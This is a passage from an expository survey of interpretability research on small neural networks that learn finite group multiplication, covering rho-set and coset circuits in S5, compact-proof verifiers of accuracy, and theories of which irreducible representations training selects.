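The first sum does not depend on $h$. The second is never negative, and it is zero when $h$ is the identity, so the correct answer has the highest logit. If the five coordinates of $v$ are all different, any other $h$ raises at least one of them, so no other answer ties with the correct one.

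The correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer equals the smallest gap between two coordinates of $v$. With $v = (-4, -2, 0, 2, 4)$, the lead is 2.

| Permutation $h = a^{-1}cb^{-1}$ | Circuit's score | Standard character |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (correct answer) | 8 | 4 |
| Swaps 1 and 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Swaps 1 and 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Swaps 1 and 5, and 2 and 4 | −4 | 0 |

GCR gives all candidates that are one swap away the same score, but this circuit scores them differently depending on the gap between the swapped coordinates. For this $v$, the standard character accounts for only 53 per cent of the variance of the circuit's logits, although the circuit multiplies perfectly. Some of the variance that the characters missed in so many $S_5$ networks may therefore come from the algorithm itself, whereas Chughtai and colleagues interpreted it as a by-product of the ReLUs.

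The sum also shows why 25 neurons are enough, even though the coset circuit seemed to need 50. A single neuron misses half the cases in which its inputs do not cancel, so the coset account pairs it with a partner whose inputs have the opposite sign. But the increases and decreases $v_{h(k)} - v_k$ in the complete sum add up to zero, because $h$ only rearranges the coordinates, so the ReLUs that respond to the increases already measure the total change. The partner neurons, where they exist, form a second circuit based on the five opposite vectors $-w_k$.

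Wu and colleagues prove that the logit peaks at the correct answer for irreps that, together with trivial ones, make up a permutation action. In $S_5$, these include the standard irrep and the five-dimensional one with a six-vector rho-set. For other irreps, they argue heuristically that the logit peaks there because the ReLU is zero for the pairs with $\tilde p = \tilde q$, which would otherwise lower the correct answer's logit most.

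The sign irrep has a cheaper circuit. With $s(a)$ again standing for the sign of $a$, two neurons and an offset of $s(c)$ give

$$s(c) - s(c)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(s(a) - s(b)\big) - s(c)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(s(b) - s(a)\big) = s(a^{-1}cb^{-1}).$$

The two ReLUs add up to $|s(a) - s(b)|$, which is 0 if the signs agree and 2 if they differ. This explains the offset in the trained networks, which is missing from the coset account.

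### How irreps and cosets fit together

A function on the group is irrep-sparse if it lies in the block of one irrep, and coset-concentrated if it is constant on the left or right cosets of some nontrivial subgroup. Chughtai and colleagues observed irrep-sparsity in trained neurons, and Stander and colleagues observed coset concentration. Wu and colleagues add a third property. A function is a projected rho-set if it has the form $x^\top \rho(g)\,y$, where $y$ belongs to a rho-set and has a nontrivial stabiliser.

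A projected rho-set is irrep-sparse because it is a combination of the entries of $\rho(g)$, and it is constant on the left cosets of the stabiliser of $y$. A neuron's vectors $p$ and $q$ come from the same rho-set, and the group can map any vector in that set to any other, so the stabilisers of $p$ and $q$ are conjugate. This is why $l$ and $r$ concentrate on the cosets of conjugate subgroups.

Neither irrep sparsity nor coset concentration is enough by itself. The standard character is irrep-sparse, but it takes its largest value only at the identity, so it is not constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup. The indicator of the subgroup $\{123, 213\}$ of $S_3$ is constant on cosets, but a third of its squared norm lies in the trivial irrep. Constant functions are also constant on the cosets of every subgroup, so coset concentration does not explain why the trained neurons have no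 trivial part.

Wu and colleagues argue that the two properties together imply a projected rho-set. Suppose $f$ is constant on the left cosets of $H$. The group permutes these cosets, and $f(g)$ is the dot product of a fixed vector with the one-hot vector of the coset $gH$. This permutation action splits into irreps. If $f$ lies in one block, only the part of each one-hot vector in that irrep affects $f(g)$, and these projected vectors form a rho-set.

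The argument works if the irrep occurs only once in the action on the cosets. This is true for the smallest rho-set of every irrep of $S_5$, but it fails for some smaller subgroups. If $H$ contains just the identity and one swap, the standard irrep occurs three times, and some functions with both properties have a coefficient matrix of rank three, which no single pair $x$, $y$ can produce. This makes little difference to the trained networks, because their fitted matrices were close to rank one, and rank one and coset concentration together always give a projected rho-set.

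For a single function in a single neuron, the new description is therefore close to the two old ones combined. It mainly adds relations between functions: how $u$ follows from $l$ and $r$, why $v$ must be the same everywhere, and which pairs of vectors a network needs.

### Why some irreps appear more often

The number of pairs may also explain why the 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on $S_5$ learned the standard irrep much more often than its product with the sign, even though both have dimension four. In the product, a permutation that sends $k$ to $m$ takes $w_k$ to $w_m$ if it is even and to $-w_m$ if it is odd. The smallest rho-set therefore has ten members, the five vectors and their negatives, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard irrep.

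| Irrep of $S_5$ | Dimension | Smallest rho-set | Neurons for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| Five × sign | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Standard × sign | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Five | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Six | 6 | 20 | 400 |

Wu and colleagues report that the irreps appear in trained networks in order of the size of their smallest rho-sets, not their dimensions. They list a minimum size of 12 for the irrep called "five", but the ten pairs of objects give it a rho-set of ten, so it ties with "standard × sign". The six-dimensional irrep never appeared, and a complete circuit for it would not fit in a hidden layer of 128 neurons.

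The pattern fits well, but only for a handful of irreps in one group, and researchers noticed it after seeing the frequencies. The counts also assume complete circuits, yet some trained networks get every product right with pairs missing. The number of pairs is therefore better read as a guide to the resources a circuit needs than as a strict minimum.

### Turning the explanation into a guarantee

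A compact proof establishes a lower bound on a network's accuracy in less time than it takes to run the network on every input. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), Gross and colleagues first used such proofs to assess explanations of small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. An inaccurate explanation should give a loose bound, and a complicated one should take longer to check.

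Wu and colleagues wrote a program, the verifier, that takes a trained network and a set of labels for its neurons. The labels give each neuron's irrep, its vectors $p$, $q$ and $v$, and a scale. The verifier works in four steps:

1. Check that the labelled vectors form rho-sets, that $v$ is constant within each circuit and that all pairs have equal weight. Then build an idealised network whose weights follow the formulas exactly.
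2. Compute the idealised network's margin, the amount by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong one. Bi-equivariance makes the margin the same for every pair of inputs, so one run of the network is enough.
3. For each pair of inputs, compute an upper bound on how far the differences between the two networks' weights could reduce the correct answer's lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin exceeds this distance bound. The trained network must answer all of these correctly.

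Suppose the idealised network gives the correct answer a lead of 6, and the distance bound for some pair is 4. Then the correct answer must lead by at least 2 in the trained network. If the distance bound is 7, the verifier cannot rule out an error, so it does not count the pair, even if the trained network answers correctly. False labels can only lower the accuracy bound, because the verifier measures the distance to the trained network without assuming the labels are correct.

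The third step saves time by bounding the logit errors instead of computing all 120 logits. A dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the verifier can bound all the logit errors for a pair of inputs at once, using the length of the vector of neuron outputs and the largest error in any candidate's output weights. For $m$ neurons, the number of operations is proportional to $m|G|^3$ for brute force and $m|G|^2$ for the verifier.

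Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on $S_5$, each with 128 neurons. The bound was at least 95 per cent for 45 of them and averaged 50.4 per cent across all 100, whose true mean accuracy was 100 per cent. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. This speedup is much smaller than expected from the formulas for a group of 120 elements, and it excludes the time spent finding the labels. The clustering step was fragile, so the team ran the labelling several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the highest bound. This is valid because no labels can raise the bound above the true accuracy, but the repeated runs mean that the whole procedure is not a quick way to check a network.

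The average combines bounds near 100 per cent for about half the networks with bounds of 0 for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 55 networks fitted the explanation, with a mean bound of 91.7 per cent. The other 45 contributed almost nothing to the overall mean.

The team built a second verifier from the coset account. It replaces each input function with its averages over the cosets and uses the worst case for anything the account does not specify. For example, many sets of numbers cancel when the product is in the right coset, but a network works badly if its numbers also nearly cancel for other products. This verifier gave a bound of 0 per cent in every experiment. Its idealised networks had positive margins, but the distance bounds were larger than those margins. The coset account leaves out the offset, but training networks without one did not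 help.

A guarantee about accuracy also provides little information about confidence. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of bounding the loss using the same idealised networks, but neither gave a useful bound.

### Networks that do not fit

The 45 networks without a rho-set explanation deviate in one or both of two ways. In some, the vector $v$ is not the same for all neurons of an irrep. The change of variables then fails, because renaming $p$ and $q$ also changes which $v$ goes with each pair. These networks had higher losses and larger weights than the others, so Wu and colleagues suspected that training had stopped at a poor local minimum. The weights still had some order, since the different vectors $v$ all lay in a single plane.

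In some other networks, some pairs $(p, q)$ are missing from the double sum, so renaming the pairs changes the sum. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum by a kind of numerical integration, which *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes for addition.

All 100 networks were irrep-sparse and coset-concentrated, including those the team could not explain, so checking these two properties would not have revealed a problem. The zero bounds did reveal one, and the researchers went back to the weights because of them. For the networks that fit the explanation, the team also replaced the trained weights with the idealised ones. The loss fell every time, so the parts of the weights that the explanation leaves out were making these networks slightly worse.

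### What the interventions on cosets establish

Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on 128 networks trained to add mod 53. Since 53 is prime, these networks cannot use the coset circuit.

| Change to networks that add mod 53 | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Exchange the left and right embeddings | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Negate both inputs to every neuron | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
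| Negate only the left input | 0% | 17.2 |
| Negate only the right input | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean −1 and variance 1 | 83.17% | 0.780 |
| Add noise with mean 1 and variance 1 | 49.80% | 1.79 |

The effects follow the same pattern as in $S_5$. Swapping the embeddings ruins performance, even though addition is commutative, because each embedding then passes through the other's linear layer.

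Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowers the loss because it roughly doubles the neurons' contribution to the logits. The linear half of each ReLU cancels when summed over the whole circuit, leaving only half the absolute value. Doubling the logits of a network that is already confident and correct roughly squares its loss. Squaring the original loss of 0.0711 gives 0.0051, close to the measured 0.0045. For $S_5$, squaring $1.97 \times 10^{-6}$ gives about $4 \times 10^{-12}$, and the measured loss was even lower, at $3.69 \times 10^{-13}$.

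McCracken and colleagues prove that, in a simple model of first-layer neurons in addition networks, each neuron fires on an approximate coset that contains the correct answer. An approximate coset is a set of numbers that lie close together when the remainders are arranged in a circle by steps of a suitable size. This is similar to the claim tested in $S_5$, but that claim was that neurons detect exact cosets of subgroups. The interventions could have refuted it and did not, but they give it little support because they come out the same way where it is false.

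Compact proofs have the opposite weakness. A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, because the bound is a theorem about the network and the researchers could prove it quickly only because the explanation was nearly right. But a bound of zero may mean that the explanation is wrong, that it is incomplete, or that the verifier's bound was looser than necessary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset verifier may have this last problem, because turning an informal account into a program requires choices that the account does not specify. Its bound of zero is best read as a sign that the coset account is incomplete, since the neurons do concentrate on cosets and the rho-set account explains why.

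Researchers have so far written such proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* identifies this as the main obstacle to using the proofs on larger models, and explores deriving them from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network trained to describe a model's activations with a few features at a time.

### Other groups

The rho-set account explains less about networks trained on other groups. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks each on $S_4$ and $A_5$ and obtained some useful bounds for both, but 48 per cent of the $S_4$ networks and 78 per cent of the $A_5$ networks did not fit the account. Missing pairs were much more common than in $S_5$. For $A_5$, the icosahedron has 12 corners, so one complete circuit takes 144 neurons. The team doubled the hidden layer to 256 neurons for this group, but this barely changed the number of missing pairs.

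The number of neurons in a complete circuit grows quickly with the size of the rho-sets. For the symmetries of a polygon with 52 sides, the corners form a rho-set for a faithful two-dimensional irrep, and a complete circuit would take 2,704 neurons. For addition mod 113, each nonzero frequency needs a rho-set of 113 vectors, which gives 12,769 pairs. Networks with a few hundred neurons learn both kinds of group, so they cannot be computing the complete double sum.

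The weights also take a different form for irreps of complex and quaternionic type. Wu and colleagues rewrote these irreps as real matrices of twice the size and found that the coefficient matrices had rank approximately two for the complex type and four for the quaternionic type. They speculate that networks run the same algorithm with complex numbers and keep the real part, but they did only preliminary tests of this.

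Coset concentration is impossible in some quaternionic irreps, such as the two-dimensional irrep of $Q_8$. Every nontrivial subgroup of $Q_8$ contains −1, which this irrep sends to minus the identity matrix. A function in this irrep's block therefore changes sign when we multiply its input by −1. If it were also constant on the cosets of a nontrivial subgroup, it would equal its own negative and be zero everywhere. Any network that uses this irrep needs an explanation that doesn't rely on cosets.

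Quaternionic irreps may also be harder to learn. *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, which expands on the comparison between the dihedral and dicyclic groups of order 104, tracks when each block gains its share of the embedding weights. In 94 of 105 dicyclic networks, the quaternionic blocks formed no earlier than the two-dimensional blocks of real type, with a median delay of about 10,500 passes through the data. The quaternionic blocks formed around when the network began to generalise. Networks with a single hidden layer and no attention also took about three times as long to learn the dicyclic group as the dihedral group. The timing suggests that forming the quaternionic blocks may delay training, but nobody has shown that it does.

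Two later studies look for structure in groups of neurons without requiring a complete set of pairs. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* sorts neurons by how similarly they activate and finds that each cluster corresponds to a Cayley graph, a diagram that joins each group element to its products with a few chosen elements. Each cluster computes partial information about the answer, and the output layer adds the results. The number of clusters needed grows only logarithmically. For groups such as pairs of remainders mod $p$, McCracken and colleagues describe the algorithm as a multidimensional version of the Chinese remainder theorem, the classical method of recovering a number from its remainders. In both cases, the neurons narrow down the answer separately and the output layer combines their results, as in the coset circuit for $S_5$.

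## Predicting which representations training selects

The explanations so far start from a trained network. Researchers examine its weights to find its key irreps and the vectors inside each block, which may differ with another random seed. Since 2023, several teams have tried to derive these results from the group and the training method alone. Their theories predict the form of a single neuron in detail, and for some groups they narrow the possible irreps to a few equally good candidates, but they do not explain what determines which of these a network learns.

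### The network with the largest margin

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues asked which network has the largest margin, defined as the smallest lead that the correct answer has over the highest-scoring wrong answer across all pairs of inputs. Scaling up the weights increases the margin without changing any answer, so networks have to be compared at the same total weight size. The margin matters for training because, under very light weight decay, the networks with the lowest possible training loss have margins close to the maximum.

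Their networks square the hidden sums, so a neuron adds $u(c)\,(l(a)+r(b))^2$ to the logit of $c$. Expanding the square gives $l(a)^2$, $r(b)^2$ and $2\,l(a)\,r(b)$, and only the last term depends on both inputs. We can subtract the mean from $u$, since it raises all candidates equally. The first two terms then add up to zero over the correct answers in the whole table, and the neuron's average contribution to the correct answer's lead is proportional to

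$$E = \sum_{a,b} l(a)\, r(b)\, u(ab).$$

In modular addition, $E$ has one term for each frequency, and each term is a product of three Fourier coefficients, one from each function. Suppose $E$ is 1 for a neuron with all its weight on one frequency. Splitting the weight equally between two frequencies multiplies each coefficient by $1/\sqrt2$. Each frequency then contributes $1/(2\sqrt2)$, and $E$ falls to 0.71. A neuron of limited size therefore does best with a single frequency.

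For addition modulo a prime $p$, Morwani and colleagues prove that in every network with the largest margin and at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, each neuron has one frequency and every nonzero frequency occurs. Every nonzero frequency occurs because such a network gives all wrong answers the same logit, and a function with one peak and a constant value elsewhere contains every frequency. The scores for 3 + 4 mod 5 had this shape once both frequencies were included.

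The same holds for irreps in groups whose irreps are all of real type, provided the sum of $d^{3/2}\chi(g)$ over the nontrivial irreps is negative for every $g$ other than the identity. $S_5$ is the largest permutation group that meets this condition, but only narrowly, since the sum for a five-cycle is −0.3. In groups that don't meet it, each neuron still has a single irrep, but only some of the irreps appear.

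The theorem also requires $2\sum d^3$ neurons, which is 1,190 for $S_5$, while Chughtai and colleagues used 128. It measures the size of the weights by adding the cubes of the neurons' lengths, whereas ordinary weight decay adds their squares. When Morwani and colleagues trained networks on $S_5$ with this cubic penalty, the margin approached the predicted value and each neuron settled in one irrep. ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay came close to the same pattern on addition mod 71, with about 90 per cent of a typical neuron's squared weight at one frequency. However, the theorem describes the best possible network, and gradient descent might not reach it.

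Another derivation of Fourier weights uses symmetry and makes no mention of margins. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, considered networks whose output stays the same when a group moves their input around, as when a network recognises a shape at any rotation. For a commutative group, each neuron has one complex weight $W(h)$ per group element. Shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights in the opposite direction, so the shifted weights must compute the same function as the original ones. Marchetti and colleagues assume that this is possible only if the two sets of weights differ, at each neuron, by a factor of absolute value 1:

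$$W(g^{-1}h) = \lambda(g)\,W(h).$$

Applying two shifts in a row multiplies their factors, so $\lambda$ is a one-dimensional representation. Setting $h = e$ shows that the weights are a multiple of the complex conjugate of $\lambda$. If the group is not commutative, the weights are matrices, and the same argument shows that they are an irrep times a fixed matrix. If the weights are also orthonormal, every irrep must appear, and one can recover the group's multiplication table from the weights.

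This theorem doesn't apply directly to the group composition task, where relabelling one input changes the answer. If the weights aren't orthonormal, it also doesn't determine which irrep each neuron carries.

### What gradient descent does to one neuron

In 2026, He and colleagues proved that training from a random start can produce neurons of this kind. They train on the whole multiplication table, using neurons that square their summed inputs and outputs so small that the network gives all candidates nearly the same probability. Lowering the loss then amounts to raising $E$ separately for each neuron, so the neurons do not influence one another. The functions $l$, $r$ and $u$ start in random directions, and the training method keeps their lengths fixed.

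Under these conditions, each neuron almost surely ends with a single nontrivial irrep, together with its conjugate if that is different. The coefficient matrices of all three functions have rank one, and their vectors match. A short calculation for an irrep $\rho$ of real type shows why they match. Write

$$l(a) = p^\top\rho(a)\,v, \qquad r(b) = w^\top\rho(b)\,q, \qquad u(c) = s^\top\rho(c)\,t.$$

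The orthogonality of matrix entries then gives

$$E = \left(\frac{|G|}{d}\right)^{2} (p\cdot s)\,(v\cdot w)\,(q\cdot t).$$

For vectors of given lengths, this is largest when $s$ points along $p$, $w$ along $v$ and $t$ along $q$. The three functions then become $p^\top\rho(a)v$, $v^\top\rho(b)q$ and $p^\top\rho(c)q$. Wu and colleagues had found this form in trained ReLU networks by fitting the weights, apart from two minus signs that cancel in $E$.

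The arithmetic that favours one frequency also favours rank one. A matrix of rank two is a sum of two column-times-row products, and dividing a limited weight equally between them again reduces $E$ to 0.71 of its value. Training could still stop at such mixed states, so He and colleagues classify all the points where it could stop. Training can reach some of them only from a set of starting weights that has probability zero. At all the others except the single-irrep states of rank one, a small change in some direction still raises $E$, and training from a random start almost surely misses these too.

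Maschke's theorem does not single out any of the many copies of an irrep inside its block. The functions $p^\top\rho(x)v$ with a fixed $v$ make up one copy, so a function lies inside a single copy exactly when its coefficient matrix has rank one. Training produces coefficient matrices of rank one, so it places each of a neuron's functions in one copy. For the six-dimensional irrep of $S_5$, the 18 entries of $p$, $v$ and $q$ determine all 108 coefficients of a neuron's three functions.

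The formula for $E$ depends only on the lengths of these vectors and on how well they match, so it does not determine their directions, and any $p$, $v$ and $q$ are equally good. The finite rho-sets in the $S_5$ networks and the coset structure that comes with them therefore need a further explanation, which probably involves the ReLU.

He and colleagues tested the theorem on a group of 21 elements that has two one-dimensional and two three-dimensional irreps of complex type besides the trivial one. Each of the 20 neurons they display concentrated in one conjugate pair, and the second singular value of the coefficient matrices shrank towards zero. But the proof concerns unlimited training on an approximate loss, which stays close to the true loss only for a fixed period. Training on the whole table also leaves no unseen products, so the theorem does not cover grokking.

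### Which irrep a neuron ends with

For neurons of equal size, the largest possible $E$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt d$, so an irrep of dimension one can reach twice the value of a real irrep of dimension four. Despite this advantage, low-dimensional irreps ended up with fewer neurons than high-dimensional ones in He and colleagues' experiments on $S_4$. They attribute this to the starting weights, which initially favor larger irreps because their blocks have more dimensions.

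A theorem covers commutative groups. If no nontrivial irrep of the group equals its own conjugate, as in addition modulo an odd number, then all nontrivial irreps are equally likely to become dominant in a neuron. In a simplified case where the phases already match at the start, the irrep with the largest initial coefficient always becomes dominant, so the outcome can be predicted from the initial weights.

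A very wide network then contains all the irreps in equal proportion. Up to a constant, its logits are 2 for the correct answer and 1 each for $a^2$ and $b^2$, which come from the squares of the hidden sums. For 3 + 4 mod 5, these extra peaks are at 3 + 3 = 1 and 4 + 4 = 3, but the correct answer, 2, still has the highest logit.

### Longer products

With more than two inputs, dimension has a stronger effect. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to predict the product of $k$ group elements. Each element is encoded as a rearrangement of one fixed list of numbers $x$, which gives one-hot vectors when $x$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The weights start close to zero, and the network must output the product's list, not just rank the candidates.

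They prove that a two-layer network whose neurons raise their sums to the $k$th power learns one irrep at a time, along with its conjugate. The next to appear is the one with the largest value of

$$\frac{\|\hat x[\rho]\|^{k+1}}{(C_\rho\, d)^{(k-1)/2}}.$$

Here $\|\hat x[\rho]\|$ measures how strongly the input list contains the irrep, and $C_\rho$ is 1 for a real irrep and 2 otherwise. With one-hot inputs, the numerator is 1 for every nontrivial irrep, so the score depends only on the irrep's dimension. For products of two elements of $S_5$, the sign irrep (dimension 1) scores 1 and the standard irrep (dimension 4) scores 1/2. For products of five elements, the scores are 1 and 1/16.

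Marchetti and colleagues regard this ordering as a form of the strong universality that Chughtai and colleagues had looked for in $S_5$, and suggest that the effect was too small to notice with two inputs. The ordering fits the main $S_5$ network, where the sign irrep appeared long before the standard one. But the theorem assumes no ties, and the two four-dimensional irreps of $S_5$ have the same score for one-hot inputs. The experiments on $S_4$ don't conflict with the ordering, because the order in which irreps appear need not match the number of neurons they receive. Those experiments also used different starting weights, with neurons that began at full length.

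The network eventually learns every irrep that the input list contains, but the number of neurons required grows quickly with $k$, the number of elements multiplied. The explicit construction uses $(k+1)\,2^k \sum d^{k+1}$ neurons. For $S_5$, this is 7,140 neurons for products of two elements and 97,888 for products of three. Two-layer networks cannot, in general, avoid the factor that grows exponentially with $k$.

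Deeper networks can use associativity to multiply $k$ elements in steps. A recurrent network can multiply its running product by each new element, so its width need not grow with $k$. A layered network can multiply neighbouring pairs in parallel and finish in about $\log_2 k$ layers. In both constructions, the matrices that combine intermediate products split into separate blocks, one for each irrep. Marchetti and colleagues found approximately this structure in recurrent networks trained on pairs of remainders, but they have not proved that training finds it in general.

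### A subspace to compute before training

Jeong and colleagues used the group to predict where a whole network's embeddings would end up. Replacing $a$ with $ga$ and $b$ with $bh$ turns $ab$ into $g(ab)h$, so these relabellings leave the task unchanged. If the task alone determines a subspace of the functions on the group, that subspace should be invariant under relabelling on both sides.

The only projectors that commute with every left and right multiplication are those onto sums of whole blocks. If a projector $P$ commutes with every right multiplication, it is determined by where it sends the one-hot vector of the identity, so it has the form $\sum_g t(g)L_g$. If it also commutes with every left multiplication, then $t(hgh^{-1}) = t(g)$, so $t$ is a combination of characters and $P$ is a combination $\sum_i c_iP_i$ of block projectors. Since $P^2 = P$ and the blocks do not overlap, $c_i^2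 = c_i$, so each $c_i$ is 0 or 1.

Jeong and colleagues define a target subspace as one made up of the whole blocks of a faithful set of irreps. A set is faithful if only the identity element maps to the identity matrix in every irrep in the set. In $S_5$, every irrep except the trivial and sign irreps is faithful by itself. The smallest target subspaces are the blocks of the two four-dimensional irreps. Each block has 16 of the 120 dimensions, and the theory does not predict which of the two training selects.

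The best readout scores candidates by a character, which requires whole blocks. If the embeddings keep only $k$ of the $d$ coordinates that are summed in the product $\rho(a)\rho(b)$, the correct answer's score falls from $d$ to $k$. However, a correct network can need less than a whole block in its embeddings. In the rho-set circuit for the standard irrep, all the left inputs $p^\top\rho(a)v$ share one $v$, so they span only four of the 16 dimensions, although the output weights need all 16.

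None of this guarantees that gradient descent will end in a target subspace, because training could break the task's symmetry. Jeong and colleagues therefore ran experiments to check.

### Giving a network the right subspace

The researchers trained networks with a single ReLU layer on 40 per cent of the $S_5$ table. Twenty unrestricted networks took a median of 64,050 steps (range 27,600 to 160,500) to reach 95 per cent accuracy on unseen products. In ten others, the researchers projected the embeddings and output weights onto the block of the standard irrep at every step. These networks reached the same accuracy in a median of 150 steps, before they had fitted all their training examples at around step 220.

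The table compares this with other restrictions.

| Subspace | Dimensions | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Median steps to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole space | 120 | 100% | 100% | 64,050 |
| Block of the standard irrep | 16 | 100% | 100% | 150 |
| Random subspace | 16 | 14.0% | 0.8% | Never |
| Main directions of a trained network | 16 | 100% | 96.9% | 3,000 |
| Half of the standard block | 8 | 35.7% | 23.4% | Never |
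| Indicators of five cosets | 5 | 1.7% | 1.7% | Never |
| Standard and trivial blocks | 17 | 100% | 100% | 150 |

The random subspace is the most informative control because it shows that reducing the number of dimensions does not help by itself. The failure of half the standard block is harder to interpret, since the restriction also applied to the output weights. The result for the coset indicators is not evidence against coset circuits. A network given only which of five cosets contains each input can distinguish 25 cases, and counting the products in each case gives a maximum accuracy of one in 60. A coset circuit instead uses left cosets for one input, right cosets for the other, and several conjugate subgroups.

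The effect is also gradual. Jeong and colleagues measured alignment, the share of the squared embedding weights in the standard block, and rotated the initial embeddings to thirteen levels between 0.14 and 0.995. Of five formulas they had chosen in advance, the best fit for the number of steps was

$$\tau = t_0 + C\,\alpha_0^{-p},$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the initial alignment. With $p$ about 3.2, doubling a low initial alignment makes generalisation roughly nine times faster. They then fitted the formula to the rotated networks alone and used it to predict the unrestricted ones, which start at about 0.133. It gave 63,158 steps, within 1.4 per cent of the observed median. The exponent varied between 3.16 and 4.18 across fits and divisions of the data, and no one has derived the formula from the training process.

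Unrestricted networks also approach the same subspace. Their median alignment is 0.545 around the time they generalise and rises to a final value of 0.905, so a network can generalise before its embeddings have settled. For most of the delay, these networks rely on the sign irrep. At step 10,000 it accounts for 96 per cent of the part of the logits that characters explain, although the sign alone does not determine the product.

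To test whether alignment causes generalisation, Jeong and colleagues paused twenty unrestricted networks at step 5,000 and rotated their embeddings to an alignment of 0.7. The networks then generalised 2.4 times sooner than without the rotation. Rotating by the same angle towards a random subspace made them generalise only 1.1 times sooner. This is better evidence than the restriction experiment that networks spend much of the delay finding the right irrep, because the embeddings were free to move anywhere after the rotation.

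### Withholding the subspace

Jeong and colleagues also restricted networks to irreps that are not faithful, which limits their accuracy. With only the sign irrep, a network's answer can depend only on whether $a$ and $b$ are even or odd. Each of the four combinations contains 3,600 pairs, whose products are the 60 permutations of one parity, occurring 60 times each. The network gives the same answer for every pair in a combination, so it is right for at most 60 of the 3,600, and its accuracy over the whole table cannot exceed 1/60.

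Let $K$ be the set of elements that every available irrep sends to the identity matrix. The network cannot distinguish inputs in the same coset of $K$, so its accuracy on multiplication is at most $1/|K|$. The same bound holds for predicting $aba^{-1}$. For other expressions, the bound depends on how often the most common answer occurs for each pair of cosets, and sometimes perfect accuracy is still possible. In $Q_8$, for example, $-1$ commutes with everything, so a network that cannot distinguish $a$ from $-a$ can still compute $a^{-1}b^{-1}ab$.

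The team compared these limits with 163 restricted configurations covering four expressions and seventeen groups. Where the irreps were not faithful, accuracy settled on average within 3 per cent of the computed value. A six-layer transformer restricted to the sign irrep got 149 of 8,640 unseen products right, the same number as a network with one hidden layer. This agreement confirms the counting argument but gives little support to the idea that training searches for a subspace, because no network can recover information that its embeddings have removed, however it learns.

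### Other groups and training methods

Restriction shortened training for all twelve groups that Jeong and colleagues tried. The table shows seven of them. $A_6$ is the group of even permutations of six objects, PSL(2,7) has 168 elements, and $Q_8 \times C_2$ consists of pairs with one element from $Q_8$ and one from $C_2$.

| Group | Elements | Smallest target subspace | Median steps, unrestricted | Median steps, restricted |
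|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_{97}$ | 97 | 2 | 8,304 | 104 |
| $A_5$ | 60 | 9 | 109,539 (3 of 5 runs) | 126 |
| $S_5$ | 120 | 16 | 64,050 | 150 |
| $A_6$ | 360 | 25 | 3,323 (4 of 5 runs) | 231 |
| $S_6$ | 720 | 25 | 1,303 | 265 |
| PSL(2,7) | 168 | 18 | Not within 300,000 | 304 |
| $Q_8 \times C_2$ | 16 | 5 | Not within 200,000 | 700 |

The last group has no faithful irrep, and only networks with a faithful set of irreps generalised. The gain is smallest for $S_6$, where unrestricted networks already learn quickly.

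When trained on small batches, unrestricted networks fitted the training data after 15,200 steps and generalised after 19,300, so there was almost no grokking. Restricted networks still needed only 260 steps. The time needed to find the irrep is therefore separate from the long wait after memorisation. Restricted transformers with up to twelve layers also generalised, mostly within a few thousand steps. In one six-layer comparison, though, the unrestricted transformer took 5,500 steps and the restricted one took 12,500.

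The method requires knowing the group, so it is useful for studying training but not as a practical shortcut. It also requires inputs on which the group acts in an explicit way, such as one-hot vectors, which it permutes. If an ordinary encoder, such as one for images, processes the elements first, the group no longer permutes the resulting features, so the block projectors have no special meaning for them.

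### All the irreps or only a few

Because of their assumptions, some of these theories predict that a network will use every irrep, but the trained $S_5$ networks use two or three.

| Analysis | Main assumptions | Irreps in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues | Largest margin, wide network, cubic penalty on weights | All nontrivial ones, for groups that meet the character condition |
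| He and colleagues, commutative groups | Unlimited width, neurons learn separately | All nontrivial ones, equally often |
| Marchetti and colleagues, sequences | Network must reproduce the target vector | All those in the input list, one at a time |
| Jeong and colleagues | Irreps must distinguish all elements | One faithful irrep can be enough |

In the sequence task, a network that leaves out an irrep cannot reproduce the corresponding part of the target vector, so some error remains until it has learned every irrep. A classifier only has to score the correct answer highest, and one faithful irrep is enough for that. Once the correct answer scores far above the others, learning more irreps reduces the loss only slightly.

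Layer width also affects which irreps a network learns. If thousands of neurons each specialize in an irrep independently, every irrep will get some neurons, but a layer of 128 may not have enough to form a working circuit for each irrep.

The weight penalty may also affect how many irreps a network learns. If neurons square their summed inputs, halving all of a neuron's weights divides its contribution to the output by eight, so eight half-size copies can replace it without changing the output. A penalty on the cubes of the weights is the same for both versions, but ordinary weight decay, which penalizes squares, is twice as large for the eight small neurons and so favours fewer, larger ones. In a single layer of ReLUs, halving the weights divides the contribution by four, and this preference disappears. The number of irreps in ReLU networks must then depend on something else, and in modular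 addition it changes with the number of layers and whether there is an embedding.

### Ties between irreps

The two four-dimensional irreps of $S_5$ are equally good by every measure in these theories, yet all twenty of Jeong and colleagues' unrestricted networks learned the standard irrep rather than standard × sign. This happened even when standard × sign had the larger share of the initial embeddings. Raising that share could reverse the outcome. Networks learned standard × sign in three of ten runs at a share of 0.15, four of five at 0.165, and all five at 0.18.

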